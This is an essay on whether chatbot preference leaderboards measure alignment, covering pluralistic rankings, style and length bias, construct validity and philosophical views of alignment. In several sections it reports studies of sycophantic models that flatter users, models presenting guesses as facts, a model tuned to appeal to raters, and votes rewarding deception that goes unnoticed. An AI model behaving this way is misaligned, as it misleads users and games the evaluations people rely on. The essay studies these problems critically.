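*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) avoids defining groups in advance. It begins with two imaginary populations that rate six models, a to f. In the first, 60% of people rank the models from a to f and 40% rank them in reverse. In the second, 50% rank a first, 30% b and 20% c, and everyone ranks f fourth. For every pair of models, the two populations produce the same win rate, so the Bradley-Terry model gives both the order a, b, c, d, e, f.

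In the second population, anyone who tries the top three models will find a favourite among them. In the first, 40% of people will find only the three models they like least. A rule that uses only the win rates must treat the two populations the same. To tell them apart, a leaderboard has to record which votes came from the same person.

The top k models in a ranking meet the researchers' standard, called local stability, unless more than 1/k of users prefer the same outside model to all k of them. For a top three, the limit is a third, so the list a, b, c fails in the first population, where 40% of users prefer f to all three.

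Haghtalab and colleagues tested this on a simulated population based on LMArena votes for 20 leading models in the 20 largest prompt categories. They generated users whose preferences varied around each category's ranking. When users stayed close to their category's ranking, the Bradley-Terry top four and top five both failed the standard. With more individual variation, only the top five failed, and with a great deal of variation, nothing failed. The researchers' own two methods passed in every case.

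The mathematical guarantee for their rankings is much weaker than these results. It limits the share of unhappy users to roughly 64/k for a list of k models, which is no restriction when the list has 64 models or fewer. The method also needs several comparisons from each person and chooses them based on that person's earlier answers, so it cannot produce a ranking from votes a platform has already collected. Many visitors may leave before completing enough comparisons, as most of Showdown's participants did.

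### When one ranking is enough

A single ranking is easy to read, and some decisions require a single winner. A company that sets one default chatbot for all its customers can't give each group its favourite. It could assign models by a robust lottery, but people would then sometimes get a model they dislike, and the assistant might behave differently from day to day. The lottery is more useful as a shortlist for a service that lets people choose. In the first example, offering both A and B would give everyone their favourite.

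The choice of rule matters less when the same model leads in every group. If one model has the highest average win rate in every group, it also has the highest average in any mix of them. If it also beats every rival within every group, the maximal and robust lotteries choose only that model. In PRISM, the same model led in all three types of conversation, but no single model led in all of HUMAINE's age groups.

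## Whether preference votes measure alignment

Calling a preference ranking an alignment ranking requires evidence that raters tend to choose the better-aligned response, even if every group of raters puts the same model first. Social scientists face the same problem when they measure intelligence or poverty, and they have developed ways to check whether a score measures what its name suggests.

### Construct validity

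A construct is something researchers cannot observe directly and have to infer from what they can observe. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) gives an example from American healthcare, where models select patients for programmes offering extra help with complex illnesses. Many of these models estimate a patient's need for care from the expected cost of that care. But people with poor access to doctors cost less than equally ill people with good access, so a model can predict costs well and still choose the wrong patients. Only 18% of the patients selected by one such model were Black, even though Black Americans have worse health on average.

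A measure has construct validity to the extent that it captures the concept it is meant to measure and not something else. It is reliable if repeating the measurement gives a similar result. Millions of votes can make a leaderboard very reliable without making it a valid measure of alignment.

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that AI researchers often go straight from a vague idea to a measuring instrument, when they should first define explicitly which observable behaviours count. A definition of alignment might include admitting uncertainty and correcting a user's false belief. Without a definition, raters apply their own. In tests for stereotypes, for instance, paid raters had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype.

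Arena's voters likewise decide for themselves what makes a response better. If alignment means pleasing users, the votes measure alignment directly, but anyone who takes it to mean honesty has to show that voters can recognise honest responses and that they reward them.

### How much length is worth on Showdown

Preference votes can follow traits that have little to do with alignment, such as length. Scale AI found that on Showdown, a response 2,000 tokens (about 1,500 English words) longer than its rival won 67% of the time, while one 2,000 tokens shorter won only 20%. Assuming that left or right placement doesn't affect votes, about 13% of these comparisons were ties, and the longer response won about 77% of the rest.

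These figures don't prove that people like length for its own sake, because the models that write more may also write better. Style control tries to separate the two by adding a term to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b + γd)))

Here d is the difference in style, such as A's length minus B's, and γ (gamma) is the effect of one unit of that difference. The computer can estimate γ together with the models' strengths because the gap in length between the same two models varies from prompt to prompt.

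Suppose model A beats model B 55% of the time when their responses are equally long, and 60% of the time when A's is 500 tokens longer. These rates correspond to leads of 35 and 70 rating points. If A's responses are always 500 tokens longer, an ordinary leaderboard shows a lead of 70 points, while one with style control shows a lead of 35.

Scale AI estimates a separate γ for length, formatting and loading time. The following table shows some models' ranks with each adjustment. Models can share a rank when their margins of error overlap.

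| Model | No style control | Loading time only | Length only | Formatting only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The Gemini models wrote the longest responses and lost the most from the adjustment for length. OpenAI's o3 often left out formatting, so it gained from the adjustment for formatting, but the other two adjustments cancelled the gain. With all three adjustments, Gemini 2.5 Pro was 53 points behind GPT-5 Chat. The same votes therefore put either Google or OpenAI first, depending on how the analyst treated style.

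### Bias or part of a good answer

In 2024, Chatbot Arena introduced style control, which adjusts its rankings for the length and formatting of responses. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang illustrate the need for it with two imaginary models, one accurate but terse and the other less accurate but long and attractively formatted. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Length had by far the largest effect.

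Li and colleagues treat style as a confounder, an outside influence that distorts the comparison, but they acknowledge that what counts as a confounder is partly a matter of interpretation. If a voter assumes that a long response is thorough without reading it, adjusting for length removes a real bias. But a response that explains its reasoning step by step is longer and may also be more likely to be right, so the adjustment would remove some of the credit for being right. Formatting can also be useful in itself, as in a numbered recipe. The regression gives a single γ, which can't distinguish between these explanations.

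An experiment could better separate the effect of length from that of content. Researchers could take one response, write a longer version with the same content, and randomly assign which version voters compare with a third response. Li and colleagues propose randomised trials for this purpose.

Tone is even harder to separate from content. Arena's *Sentiment Control* used a language model to label the tone of responses. Very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative responses also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, which Arena attributes to requests such as "Roast me". Those users asked for an insulting tone, so adjusting for tone also removes some of the credit for doing the task.

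An experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was among the models that fell in the ranking when Arena adjusted for tone, emojis and formatting. Meta had customised this version to appeal to human raters, according to a statement from the leaderboard's operators that Willison (2025) reproduced. It makes sense for a company to discount such an advantage if it wants a model for difficult technical work, but the unadjusted ranking may be the better guide if it wants a chatbot people enjoy talking to.

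Style control also usually assumes that everyone reacts to style in the same way. If a longer response gains 40 points in one group of raters and none in another group of the same size, a shared adjustment would subtract about 20 points in both. The response would then be rated about 20 points too high in the first group and 20 too low in the second, so the 40-point difference between the groups would remain. Estimating γ separately for each group would avoid this, if there were enough votes.

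### Do raters reward agreement?

A response can also win votes through sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to treat the participant's behaviour as either justified or unjustified. People who received approval rated the responses 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to use the model again. They also became more certain that they had been right and were 10% less willing to apologise or make amends.

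The experiment compared approval with disapproval, so it doesn't show that people prefer flattery to a balanced opinion. Cheng and colleagues published an extended version in *Science* in 2026, with three experiments and 2,405 participants.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), a Duke University study, used a fairer alternative. It compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. An "objective" version was told to judge claims on their merits while staying respectful, two others were told to be mildly or strongly sycophantic, and a baseline had no such instructions. Naveed and Fain first tested how often each version still gave the right answer after a simulated user had repeatedly argued for a wrong one. The objective version did so 81.9% of the time, the baseline 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%.

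Two hundred people then each discussed three policy questions, such as whether to ban single-use plastics, with one of the versions. On a five-point scale, the objective version averaged 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the baseline. Participants also found the objective version less respectful than any other. But they did not rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the baseline.

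The policy questions had no correct answers and the accuracy test was separate, so participants did not knowingly choose errors over accuracy. The instructions changed the model's tone as well as its tendency to agree, so people may have disliked how the objective version disagreed with them rather than the disagreement itself.

Existing preference data show how far agreement matters when people compare responses. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined Chatbot Arena, the Community Alignment dataset and HH-RLHF, a collection of paid workers' choices from Anthropic. A language model scored how strongly each response agreed with the user. The table shows how the preferred response compared with the rejected one:

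| Dataset | More agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Agreement is often appropriate, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues also had the model judge whether the user's claim was valid. On factual claims that the model judged valid, the gap in Chatbot Arena was 14.2 points. On moral claims that it judged invalid, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Arena's voters therefore favoured agreement most strongly on a type of claim where agreeing was probably wrong, while Community Alignment's raters slightly preferred the less agreeable response.

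These datasets differ in their responses and instructions as well as their raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that Arena's voters pick the responses they personally like, while Community Alignment's raters may think more about values. The validity labels are also open to dispute, especially on moral questions. The automated grader's verdicts on inappropriate agreement matched the majority of three human judges in 92% of 299 test cases, but those judges were among the paper's authors.

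Votes do contain information about accuracy. Jung and colleagues found that LMArena voters usually pick the correct response when only one of the two is correct. The economist Caoui estimates that improvements in model intelligence account for 61% of the average user's welfare gain, and 71% for coding. But welfare estimates of this kind are inferred from what people choose, so they would also include the enjoyment of flattery.

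### Sounding sure

Many voters cannot check an answer and have to judge it by how sure it sounds. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that this is a poor guide. Three quarters of the models' wrong answers contained no hedge such as "I may be mistaken". Answers were wrong 64% of the time with a hedge and 40% of the time without one.

Hedges affect how people respond. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports an experiment on people working with an AI system. The researchers added hedges to exactly those messages in which the system was wrong. The hedges reduced participants' acceptance of these messages from 59% to 34%, and participants judged the messages less likely to be correct.

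A real system cannot identify exactly which of its messages are wrong. When the researchers added hedges based on the system's own uncertainty, it hedged on 29 wrong messages and 13 correct ones. Acceptance of correct messages was 18 percentage points lower than without hedging, although with so little data the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09). If the effect is real and carries over to leaderboards, a model that hedges when it is uncertain could lose votes even when it is right.

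### When groups read the same answer differently

A score has measurement invariance if it reflects the same quantity in the same way in every group. Heights reported on dating websites lack this property. Jacobs and Wallach cite a study in which both men and women overstated their height, but men did so more often and by more. Comparing the reported heights would therefore exaggerate the height difference between men and women.

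Chatbot ratings could have the same problem. Two groups may want equally honest answers, but one may take hedging as a sign of honesty and the other as a way of avoiding the question. The second group would then give a lower score to a model that hedges often. A third group may recognise the model's honesty but care more about warmth.

The next table shows how this works with invented scores out of 10. Model A hedges when it is unsure, and model B rarely does. All three groups rate model A's warmth at 5 and model B's at 8. The overall score is a weighted average of the honesty and warmth scores.

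| | Takes hedging as honesty | Takes hedging as evasion | Cares more about warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty score for A | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| Honesty score for B | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Weight given to honesty | 75% | 75% | 30% |
| Overall score for A | 7.25 | 5.0 | 5.9 |
| Overall score for B | 6.5 | 6.5 | 7.4 |
| A's lead | +0.75 | −1.5 | −1.5 |

With these scores as strengths in the Bradley-Terry formula, the first group chooses A 68% of the time. The second and third groups both choose it 18% of the time, so no number of votes can distinguish them.

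The difference matters to a developer. People who mistake A's hedging for evasion might prefer A if it explained why it was unsure, or if they knew how often its confident answers were right. Neither would help with people who understand A and want something warmer. They may need a different model, or at least a different tone.

### Evidence that could tell them apart

Researchers could ask raters for their reasons. In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot and chose one to continue with. 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. They were especially likely to say it understood them best or was the easiest to talk to, but no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. Many of them apparently wanted good company and knew they were choosing it.

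A short list of reasons may be enough to explain people's choices in a large study. In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025), 50 people picked the reason behind a choice between two responses. When given 21 categories of preference, they needed the option "other" only 8% of the time. But people can misjudge what they are responding to. Cheng and colleagues found that participants called the sycophantic chatbot "objective" or "fair" about as often as they did the critical one.

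Separate ratings for each quality would also help. In the table, the second group scores A low for honesty, while the third scores it high but still prefers B. HUMAINE has separate judgments of each quality from known groups, but many of those on trust and safety are ties, and participants' general impressions seem to have influenced all of these judgments. A group that dislikes A's tone might therefore mark it down for honesty too.

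Anchor items deal with this problem by using responses whose quality is already known. Suppose raters see a correct response that hedges and a wrong one that sounds certain. They choose which is more trustworthy and which they would rather receive, then choose again after learning which is correct. Raters who misread the hedge should change both choices, while those who recognised the better response but preferred the other's manner have less reason to change either.

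Some existing data come close. Jung and colleagues had LMArena votes on questions with one correct answer, but LMArena has too little information about its voters for researchers to compare groups. Community Alignment records its raters' countries, so researchers could use the validity labels from Bhattacharjee and colleagues to compare how raters in each country respond when a chatbot agrees with a false claim. People would first need to check the labels, preferably in all five countries, because an automated grader could itself label polite disagreement differently in Hindi than in English.

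CoVal, a dataset by Hitzig and colleagues, is better suited to finding people who want different things, because its participants also rated criteria for a good answer. Two people who rate a criterion in opposite ways disagree about what the chatbot should do. But they can endorse the same criterion, such as a neutral tone, and still disagree about whether a response meets it. Researchers would have to ask both people to judge the same response against the criterion to detect that disagreement.

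## Whether alignment belongs to the model or to a relation with people

Two groups of raters may understand a chatbot's responses equally well and still want different things from it. If so, it is unclear what would make one model better aligned than another. Perhaps a model is aligned or misaligned regardless of what anyone thinks of it, or perhaps it can only be aligned with somebody, as a person can only be somebody's neighbour.

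An invented case will help compare the possible answers. Younger and older raters judge the same responses from two models, A and B. Younger raters choose A 60% of the time, older raters choose B 60% of the time, and there are enough votes to rule out chance. A recommends a course of action in a friendly tone, while B sets out the options and hedges uncertain claims. Experts find that A presents a guess as an established fact in 12% of its responses, and B in 4%. Nobody has yet asked the raters whether they noticed these guesses.

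### A fixed standard

On one view, alignment is a property of the model. A model is aligned if its behaviour meets a fixed standard, such as its developer's intentions, a written specification or a set of moral principles. Raters' judgements are evidence of whether it does, and they can be wrong.

People who hold this view still have to choose the standard. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six possible targets. The table applies them to an invented user who tells a chatbot to write a furious resignation letter and send it tonight:

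| Target | What the chatbot should do | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the user literally asks | Sends the most furious letter it can write |
| Expressed intentions | What the user means | Sends an angry letter that still works as a resignation |
| Revealed preferences | What the user's behaviour shows they prefer | Writes a harsh letter, because the user has always picked harsh drafts |
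| Informed preferences | What the user would want if rational and well informed | Points out that staff who leave this week lose their bonus |
| Interests | What is objectively good for the user | Urges the user to find another job first |
| Values | What it morally ought to do | Leaves out a false accusation against a colleague |

Preference votes fit the third target best, and Gabriel gives three reasons not to rely on that target. People sometimes choose things that harm them. They also have preferences, some malicious, about how others should live. And people who have had few opportunities often learn to expect little, so their choices understate what they deserve. Similarly, someone used to evasive chatbots might be too easily pleased by a slightly less evasive one. Gabriel concludes that an AI system cannot become ethical just by learning from people's existing choices.

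In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) propose a standard based on the system's social role, such as the role of a good assistant. They want everyone with a stake in the system to negotiate and agree on the norms for that role. Whether a response follows those norms is a different question from whether people like it. Patients could help write the rules for doctors, for example, and still like a doctor who breaks them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise current training methods for confusing the two kinds of judgement. A rater might prefer one response overall and still judge the other more honest, but a single vote cannot record both opinions.

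Models seem to differ consistently when researchers apply one standard to them all. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026) scored models for alignment on several kinds of task. Ability explained 43% of the differences between models on GDPVal, a set of professional tasks, and 50% on Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line. A component unrelated to ability explained another 39% on each, although the evidence for it on GDPVal was borderline. The paper concludes that task alignment is a stable trait that carries over across domains. This supports the idea that alignment belongs to the model, but only alignment as defined by the researchers' chosen standard.

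A more serious difficulty is that somebody has to apply the standard, and its principles can conflict. For example, a chatbot that helps with every request will sometimes do harm, but avoiding all possible harm would often make it useless. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) compares the people who label training data with judges, who also have to weigh principles against each other without a rule. If raters decide how to weigh the principles, their own values again become part of the verdict.

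How much this matters depends on a dispute in legal philosophy. H. L. A. Hart thought judges have a real choice when the rules don't settle a case, while Ronald Dworkin thought even hard cases usually have a right answer. If Hart's view also holds for chatbots, a fixed standard can settle the clear cases but not the hard ones.

In the example, someone who holds the fixed-standard view would say that B is better aligned on honesty, because it presents guesses as facts only a third as often as A does. They would treat the younger raters' preference for A as evidence of its appeal, and perhaps as a sign that those raters had missed the guesses. They would advise stopping A from presenting guesses as facts before considering anyone's taste in tone. If both models disguised guesses equally often, they would rate equally on this standard, and the difference between age groups would be a matter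 of taste.

### Alignment with somebody

On the relational view, calling a model "aligned" is incomplete without saying with whom. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) asks whether a system is "aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost" rather than whether it is aligned. He borrows a framework from economics in which a principal delegates a task to an agent. Delegation to an AI system can go wrong because the system has the wrong objective, because the principal cannot see what it is doing, or because several principals want different things. A system with a well-specified objective and no hidden behaviour could therefore still be misaligned for some of the people it affects.

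LaCroix counts people as principals even if they never use the system. For instance, when police forces use software to predict crime, the residents of the areas it sends officers to have the least opportunity to correct its errors. A leaderboard leaves such people out unless they vote.

Alignment can be a relation and still be a matter of fact. It is a fact that Paris is north of Madrid and south of Brussels, even though "north" is incomplete until one says north of where. Similarly, A could in fact be better aligned with younger people's values and worse aligned with older people's. *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (2024) notes that a system aligned with one country's cultural preferences could be misaligned with another population.

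Alignment can also be a relation with something other than people. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, call alignment a binary relation between some x and some y, where y can be a developer's intentions or an external moral standard. The fixed-standard view therefore also treats alignment as a relation in this sense. The disagreement is about whether y has to be the values of particular people.

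Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, describe three ways for one model to serve people who disagree:

- Overton pluralism: the model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of opinions that the public finds acceptable.
- Steerable pluralism: the model takes on a particular perspective when somebody asks for it.
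- Distributional pluralism: the model gives each answer as often as a named population would.

These can have very different effects on users. Assume that every rater in the example has a fixed preference for either A's style or B's, and that the two age groups are the same size. The following shares of people would then get the style they prefer:

| Arrangement | Younger | Older | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
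| Everyone gets A | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| One model uses each style half the time, like the population | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Younger people get A and older people get B | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Each user chooses | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Matching the population is no better here than giving everyone A, because the model chooses its style at random. Sorensen and colleagues recommend distributional pluralism mainly for other purposes, such as simulating a survey. They also point out that this approach would reproduce harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity, and that nobody has settled which population a general chatbot should match.

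A model that people like may resemble them less. Sorensen and colleagues compared models' answers to multiple-choice opinion questions with the answers of people in several countries, using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero if two sets of answers have the same distribution. For Gemma 7B, a small Google model, the distance from Americans' answers was 0.36 before alignment training and 0.52 afterwards. The distance between Americans and Japanese people was only 0.26. The trained models concentrated their answers on fewer options than people did. "Aligned with Americans" could therefore mean that Americans approve of a model or that it answers as they do, and a model can improve on one while getting worse on the other.

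On the relational view, a chatbot that writes convincing scam messages is well aligned with scammers. Naming the group a chatbot is aligned with therefore doesn't show that the alignment is desirable. Gabriel raises a similar problem about societies. He argues that, unless one accepts a naive form of cultural relativism, a practice that oppresses people may call for limits on AI even if most of the society supports it. LaCroix answers that institutions have to decide whose interests count and give the people affected a way to contest the decision. This is reasonable, but the institutions still need some standard beyond the groups' own preferences.

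Age may also be a poor way to define the group a model is aligned with. In the example, 40% of younger people prefer the model that their group ranks second. Sorensen (2025), in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, grouped raters by the values that seemed to underlie their judgements. These groups predicted judgements far better than the same number of demographic groups. The comparison gives the value groups an advantage, because Sorensen inferred the values from raters' judgements, but it still suggests that "people who want a direct recommendation" could be a more useful population than "people under 35".

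In the example, someone who holds the relational view would publish a separate result for each of the two age groups and name no overall winner. They would advise a company to let users choose between the models and to ask who else the disguised guesses might affect. For instance, a user might pass on A's bad medical advice to a relative who never voted.

### A tendency to win approval

A sugar cube is soluble even if nobody ever puts it in water, because it would dissolve if somebody did. Some philosophers similarly hold that a tomato is red because it would look red to people with normal eyesight in daylight. On this view, colour is a response-dependent property, meaning that it consists in a thing's tendency to produce certain responses in certain observers under certain conditions.

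Alignment could be a model's tendency to produce certain responses in people. Model A, for example, would be aligned with younger people if it had a stable tendency to win their approval under given conditions. This tendency would belong to the model, as redness belongs to a tomato, but one cannot describe it without mentioning people. On the relational view, alignment could instead be a relation to people's interests, which a model might serve even if they disliked it. If alignment consists in approval, a model that its users would never approve of cannot be aligned with them.

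In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), David Lewis suggested an account of this kind for value in general, on which something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. He took valuing something to be wanting to want it, and conditions to be ideal when we have the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. A smoker may want a cigarette but wish not to want it, so smoking would fail Lewis's test for that person. Flattery could fail in the same way, but votes record which response people want and hardly ever whether they want to want it.

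The account also leaves open who "we" are. If younger and older people would still value different things under ideal conditions, there may be no single answer for both. John MacFarlane's *Assessment Sensitivity* (2014) offers one way to understand such disagreements. If one person calls olives tasty and another denies it, they seem to contradict each other, although neither is mistaken about olives. MacFarlane argues that the claim is true or false only relative to the taste of whoever assesses it. Someone who calls olives tasty and later dislikes them should therefore withdraw the earlier claim.

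If "better aligned" depends on who is judging, as "tasty" does, the headline "A is the best-aligned model" can be true for a younger reader and false for an older one. This is plausible for a friendly tone but much less so for a guess about a drug dose, which is right or wrong whoever reads it.

The response-dependent view needs a description of the right conditions, and the results may depend heavily on them. The raters in the example might vote as follows:

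| Conditions | Younger raters choose A | Older raters choose A |
|---|---|---|
| First reading, models' names hidden | 60% | 40% |
| After learning which claims were guesses | 46% | 38% |

Under the better-informed conditions, both groups prefer B. If the first reading is what counts, however, a model that fools its raters is aligned with them. One could instead require that people be well informed and think clearly, but then somebody has to define clear thinking, which brings back a standard independent of approval. Gabriel adds that even someone with perfect information and sound reasoning may still want to hurt somebody. Colour is an easier case, because most people's eyes work alike and daylight is simple to describe.

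Approval can also hide differences in how models reach their answers. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) tested models on decisions for organisations. In one domain, it found that the models were about equally accurate but differed greatly in how faithfully they followed an organisation's policy. Two models could likewise win the same approval on the tested prompts but behave differently on new ones.

Someone who holds this view would report each model's approval rates for the two age groups, together with the conditions, as in the table. They would advise the developer to repeat the test with informed raters, and perhaps again after people had acted on the models' advice. If the age difference disappears, the developer has no reason to build separate models for the two groups. If it remains, A and B simply have different tendencies with different people.

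### One word for several things

*The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) suggests that people may disagree about alignment partly because the word has no settled meaning. The paper compares it to what political theorists call an empty signifier, a term that people can unite behind because each group gives it its own meaning. Nearly everyone can support AI that is "aligned with human values" if nobody specifies the values.

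Researchers have to be more definite when they collect data, and Kirk and colleagues identify two choices they make. They can ask about general quality or about named qualities. They can also give raters a detailed definition or let them use their own. The table gives an example of each combination:

| | General quality | Named qualities |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers supply the definition | Raters choose the best summary with detailed guidance on what makes one good | Raters judge the safety of a Google model by rules drawn from the company's AI principles |
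| Raters use their own definition | Chatbot Arena visitors choose the better response | Anthropic's raters decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" mean |

A difference between age groups means something different in each row. If the researchers supplied a definition, some raters have probably misunderstood or misapplied it, so the difference is an error to reduce. If raters used their own definitions, the difference may be what the researchers were looking for. Kirk and colleagues ask researchers to state which of these they intend. Their argument also gives others a reason to use narrower terms than "alignment", though they don't propose giving up the word.

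Jha and colleagues show that the different meanings can conflict in practice. They distinguish three aims that people call alignment:

- reliably doing the task that people set
- avoiding harm to society, such as misinformation or discrimination
- not pursuing goals that could lead an advanced AI system to take control from people

Suppose a developer makes a chatbot invent fewer facts. This is progress towards the first aim and usually towards the second. But some researchers who worry about a takeover might object, because the change makes the system more capable without making its goals safer. If they all say only that they are for or against "alignment", they will have trouble seeing what they disagree about. Jha and colleagues recommend more specific terms for the harms and benefits involved. In *Scopes of Alignment*, Varshney, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) would also specify the audience,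 which can range from a single user to the general public.

Replacing "alignment" with narrower words helps only if people agree on what those words mean. Kirk and colleagues quote a Polish dictionary from 1745 that defines a horse by saying everyone can see what a horse is. People can agree that easily on the length of a response, but not on whether it is "harmless" or "fair". Gabriel describes a review of 84 documents on AI ethics that found growing agreement on five principles, including fairness and privacy, but the documents differed on how to interpret the principles and whom they applied to. Fairness, for instance, might concern only how a system makes decisions, or also who benefits from it. Using these five principles in place of "alignment" could therefore lead to a separate dispute about what each one means.

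Splitting "alignment" into separate qualities also doesn't settle which chatbot to offer. A company that learns that B is more honest and A is friendlier still has to choose one or decide how to offer both. But it can now see what it would give up by choosing either one, which a single alignment score would have hidden.

Someone who prefers narrower terms would therefore not call either model in the example better aligned. They would report that B presents fewer guesses as facts, and that younger raters prefer A's responses while older raters prefer B's. They would advise the researchers to ask raters about directness, friendliness and hedging separately, because the two age groups may disagree about only one of them.

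### From a changing ranking to a property of the raters

Several studies have found that chatbot rankings change with the raters, but the rankings also change when the raters stay the same and a model is replaced. The PRISM participants, for example, placed the same three weak models at the bottom in every region of birth. Evidence that raters affect the rankings therefore does not show that alignment is a property of the raters alone, and the same reasoning applies to the model.

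A ranking can differ between groups only if there is a group-by-model interaction, which requires the models to differ as well as the groups. If models A and B always gave identical responses, no two groups could really disagree about them. A ranking that changes between groups is therefore, at most, evidence of a relation between models and raters.

The behaviour of AI systems in use depends on several things at once in much the same way. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, write it as

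B = f(M, S, C)

Here B is the system's behaviour, M is the model, S is everything built around the model (such as instructions, memory and tools), and C is the context, including who the users are. The researchers tested three models with four sets of instructions. One set, which told the models to help users check the answers, raised one model's score for such help to the maximum but had no measurable effect on another's. Helping users check answers therefore does not seem to be a property of the instructions alone.

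A ranking that changes with the raters is not enough to show that alignment is a relation with people, because people can disagree about something that has a right answer. Suppose that model A answers every question in a test correctly, while model B's answers are wrong but convincing. A group that spots many of the errors chooses A 70% of the time, while a group that is more easily fooled chooses A only 45% of the time. The two groups rank the models in opposite orders, even though A's answers are correct whichever group rates them.

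The relational conclusion also requires that the raters understood the responses and that there is no independent standard they could be getting wrong. Researchers can test the first assumption with the methods described in the previous section. Supporters of a fixed standard reject the second, and no number of votes will settle that disagreement.

Agreement between groups also proves little about a fixed standard. If younger and older raters both preferred A, they might have recognised that it was better, but they might also share a taste or have missed the same errors.

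### A ranking that names no population

The dependence on raters shows that some leaderboard publishers claim too much. In the example, A ranks first if younger raters cast more than half of the votes, and B ranks first if they cast less than half. If a publisher ranks A first without describing who voted, readers can't tell whether the result applies to them, even if the publisher counted every vote correctly.

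A ranking that doesn't specify its population still describes whoever happened to vote, so it isn't neutral. Kirk and colleagues warn that vague claims about alignment can present the values of a few American workers or interested internet users as universal. A leaderboard has the same problem if its title mentions "human preference" but its voters are mostly young and use chatbots for programming.

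The omission does little harm when every group prefers the same model, but the publisher can know this only for groups it has measured.

A fuller claim might be that, among people who visited this site in November, wrote their own prompts and did not know the models' names, A won 53% of the decided votes against B. This is less impressive than "A is better aligned", but it avoids the disputed word "aligned" and is true on all four views of alignment. Supporters of a fixed standard can treat it as imperfect evidence, and supporters of the relational view can see whose preferences it describes. It also gives the conditions that a response-dependent account requires.

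Even this claim would not show how well a product built on the model serves the same people. Vishwarupe and colleagues imagine two medical services that use the same model. One passes on the model's first answer to a question about drug interactions, while the other makes the model ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. The services could differ greatly in safety, but votes on the model's responses could not distinguish them. The researchers also examined eleven benchmarks, including Chatbot Arena, and found that none explicitly scored whether a response helps users check it.

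### Standards to keep out of the vote

Some standards may be unsuitable for this kind of vote, whoever the voters are. The clearest example is the rule that a chatbot should not deceive its users. A voter who notices a deception will usually vote against the response, but one who doesn't may vote for it because of the deception. Votes can therefore reward deception that is skilful enough to go unnoticed. Voters who choose a response without noticing its deception have not agreed to be deceived.

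Votes also leave out people who are affected by a chatbot but don't rate it. Suppose 90% of a chatbot's users like its ability to write convincing fake reviews. The shops that lose customers and the people who trust the reviews have no vote on the leaderboard, and counting the users' votes more accurately would not help them. Gabriel describes rights as claims that can override the general benefit, and suggests human rights as one basis for limits on AI because people from many moral traditions support them. He acknowledges that the most widely accepted rights, such as protection from violence, cover only some of the choices an AI system faces.

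Gabriel also suggests using the "veil of ignorance", philosopher John Rawls's thought experiment in which people choose rules without knowing their own social position or moral beliefs. Gabriel thinks they would want safe AI and would rule out actions that benefit nobody. They would probably also accept a rule against deceiving users, since any of them could be the user who relies on a false answer. They might allow exceptions, but they would have little reason to let a chatbot deceive people just because other users enjoyed its responses.

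Someone has to decide which standards a vote cannot override. If developers decide alone, they can impose their own values and call them safety. Gabriel warns that imposing a single moral doctrine through powerful technology could become a form of domination, even if the doctrine were correct. Sorensen and colleagues allow for top-down restrictions on what a pluralistic model may say, but admit that the choice of restrictions can be subjective or arbitrary. They also warn, however, that majority rule can lead to a tyranny of the majority.

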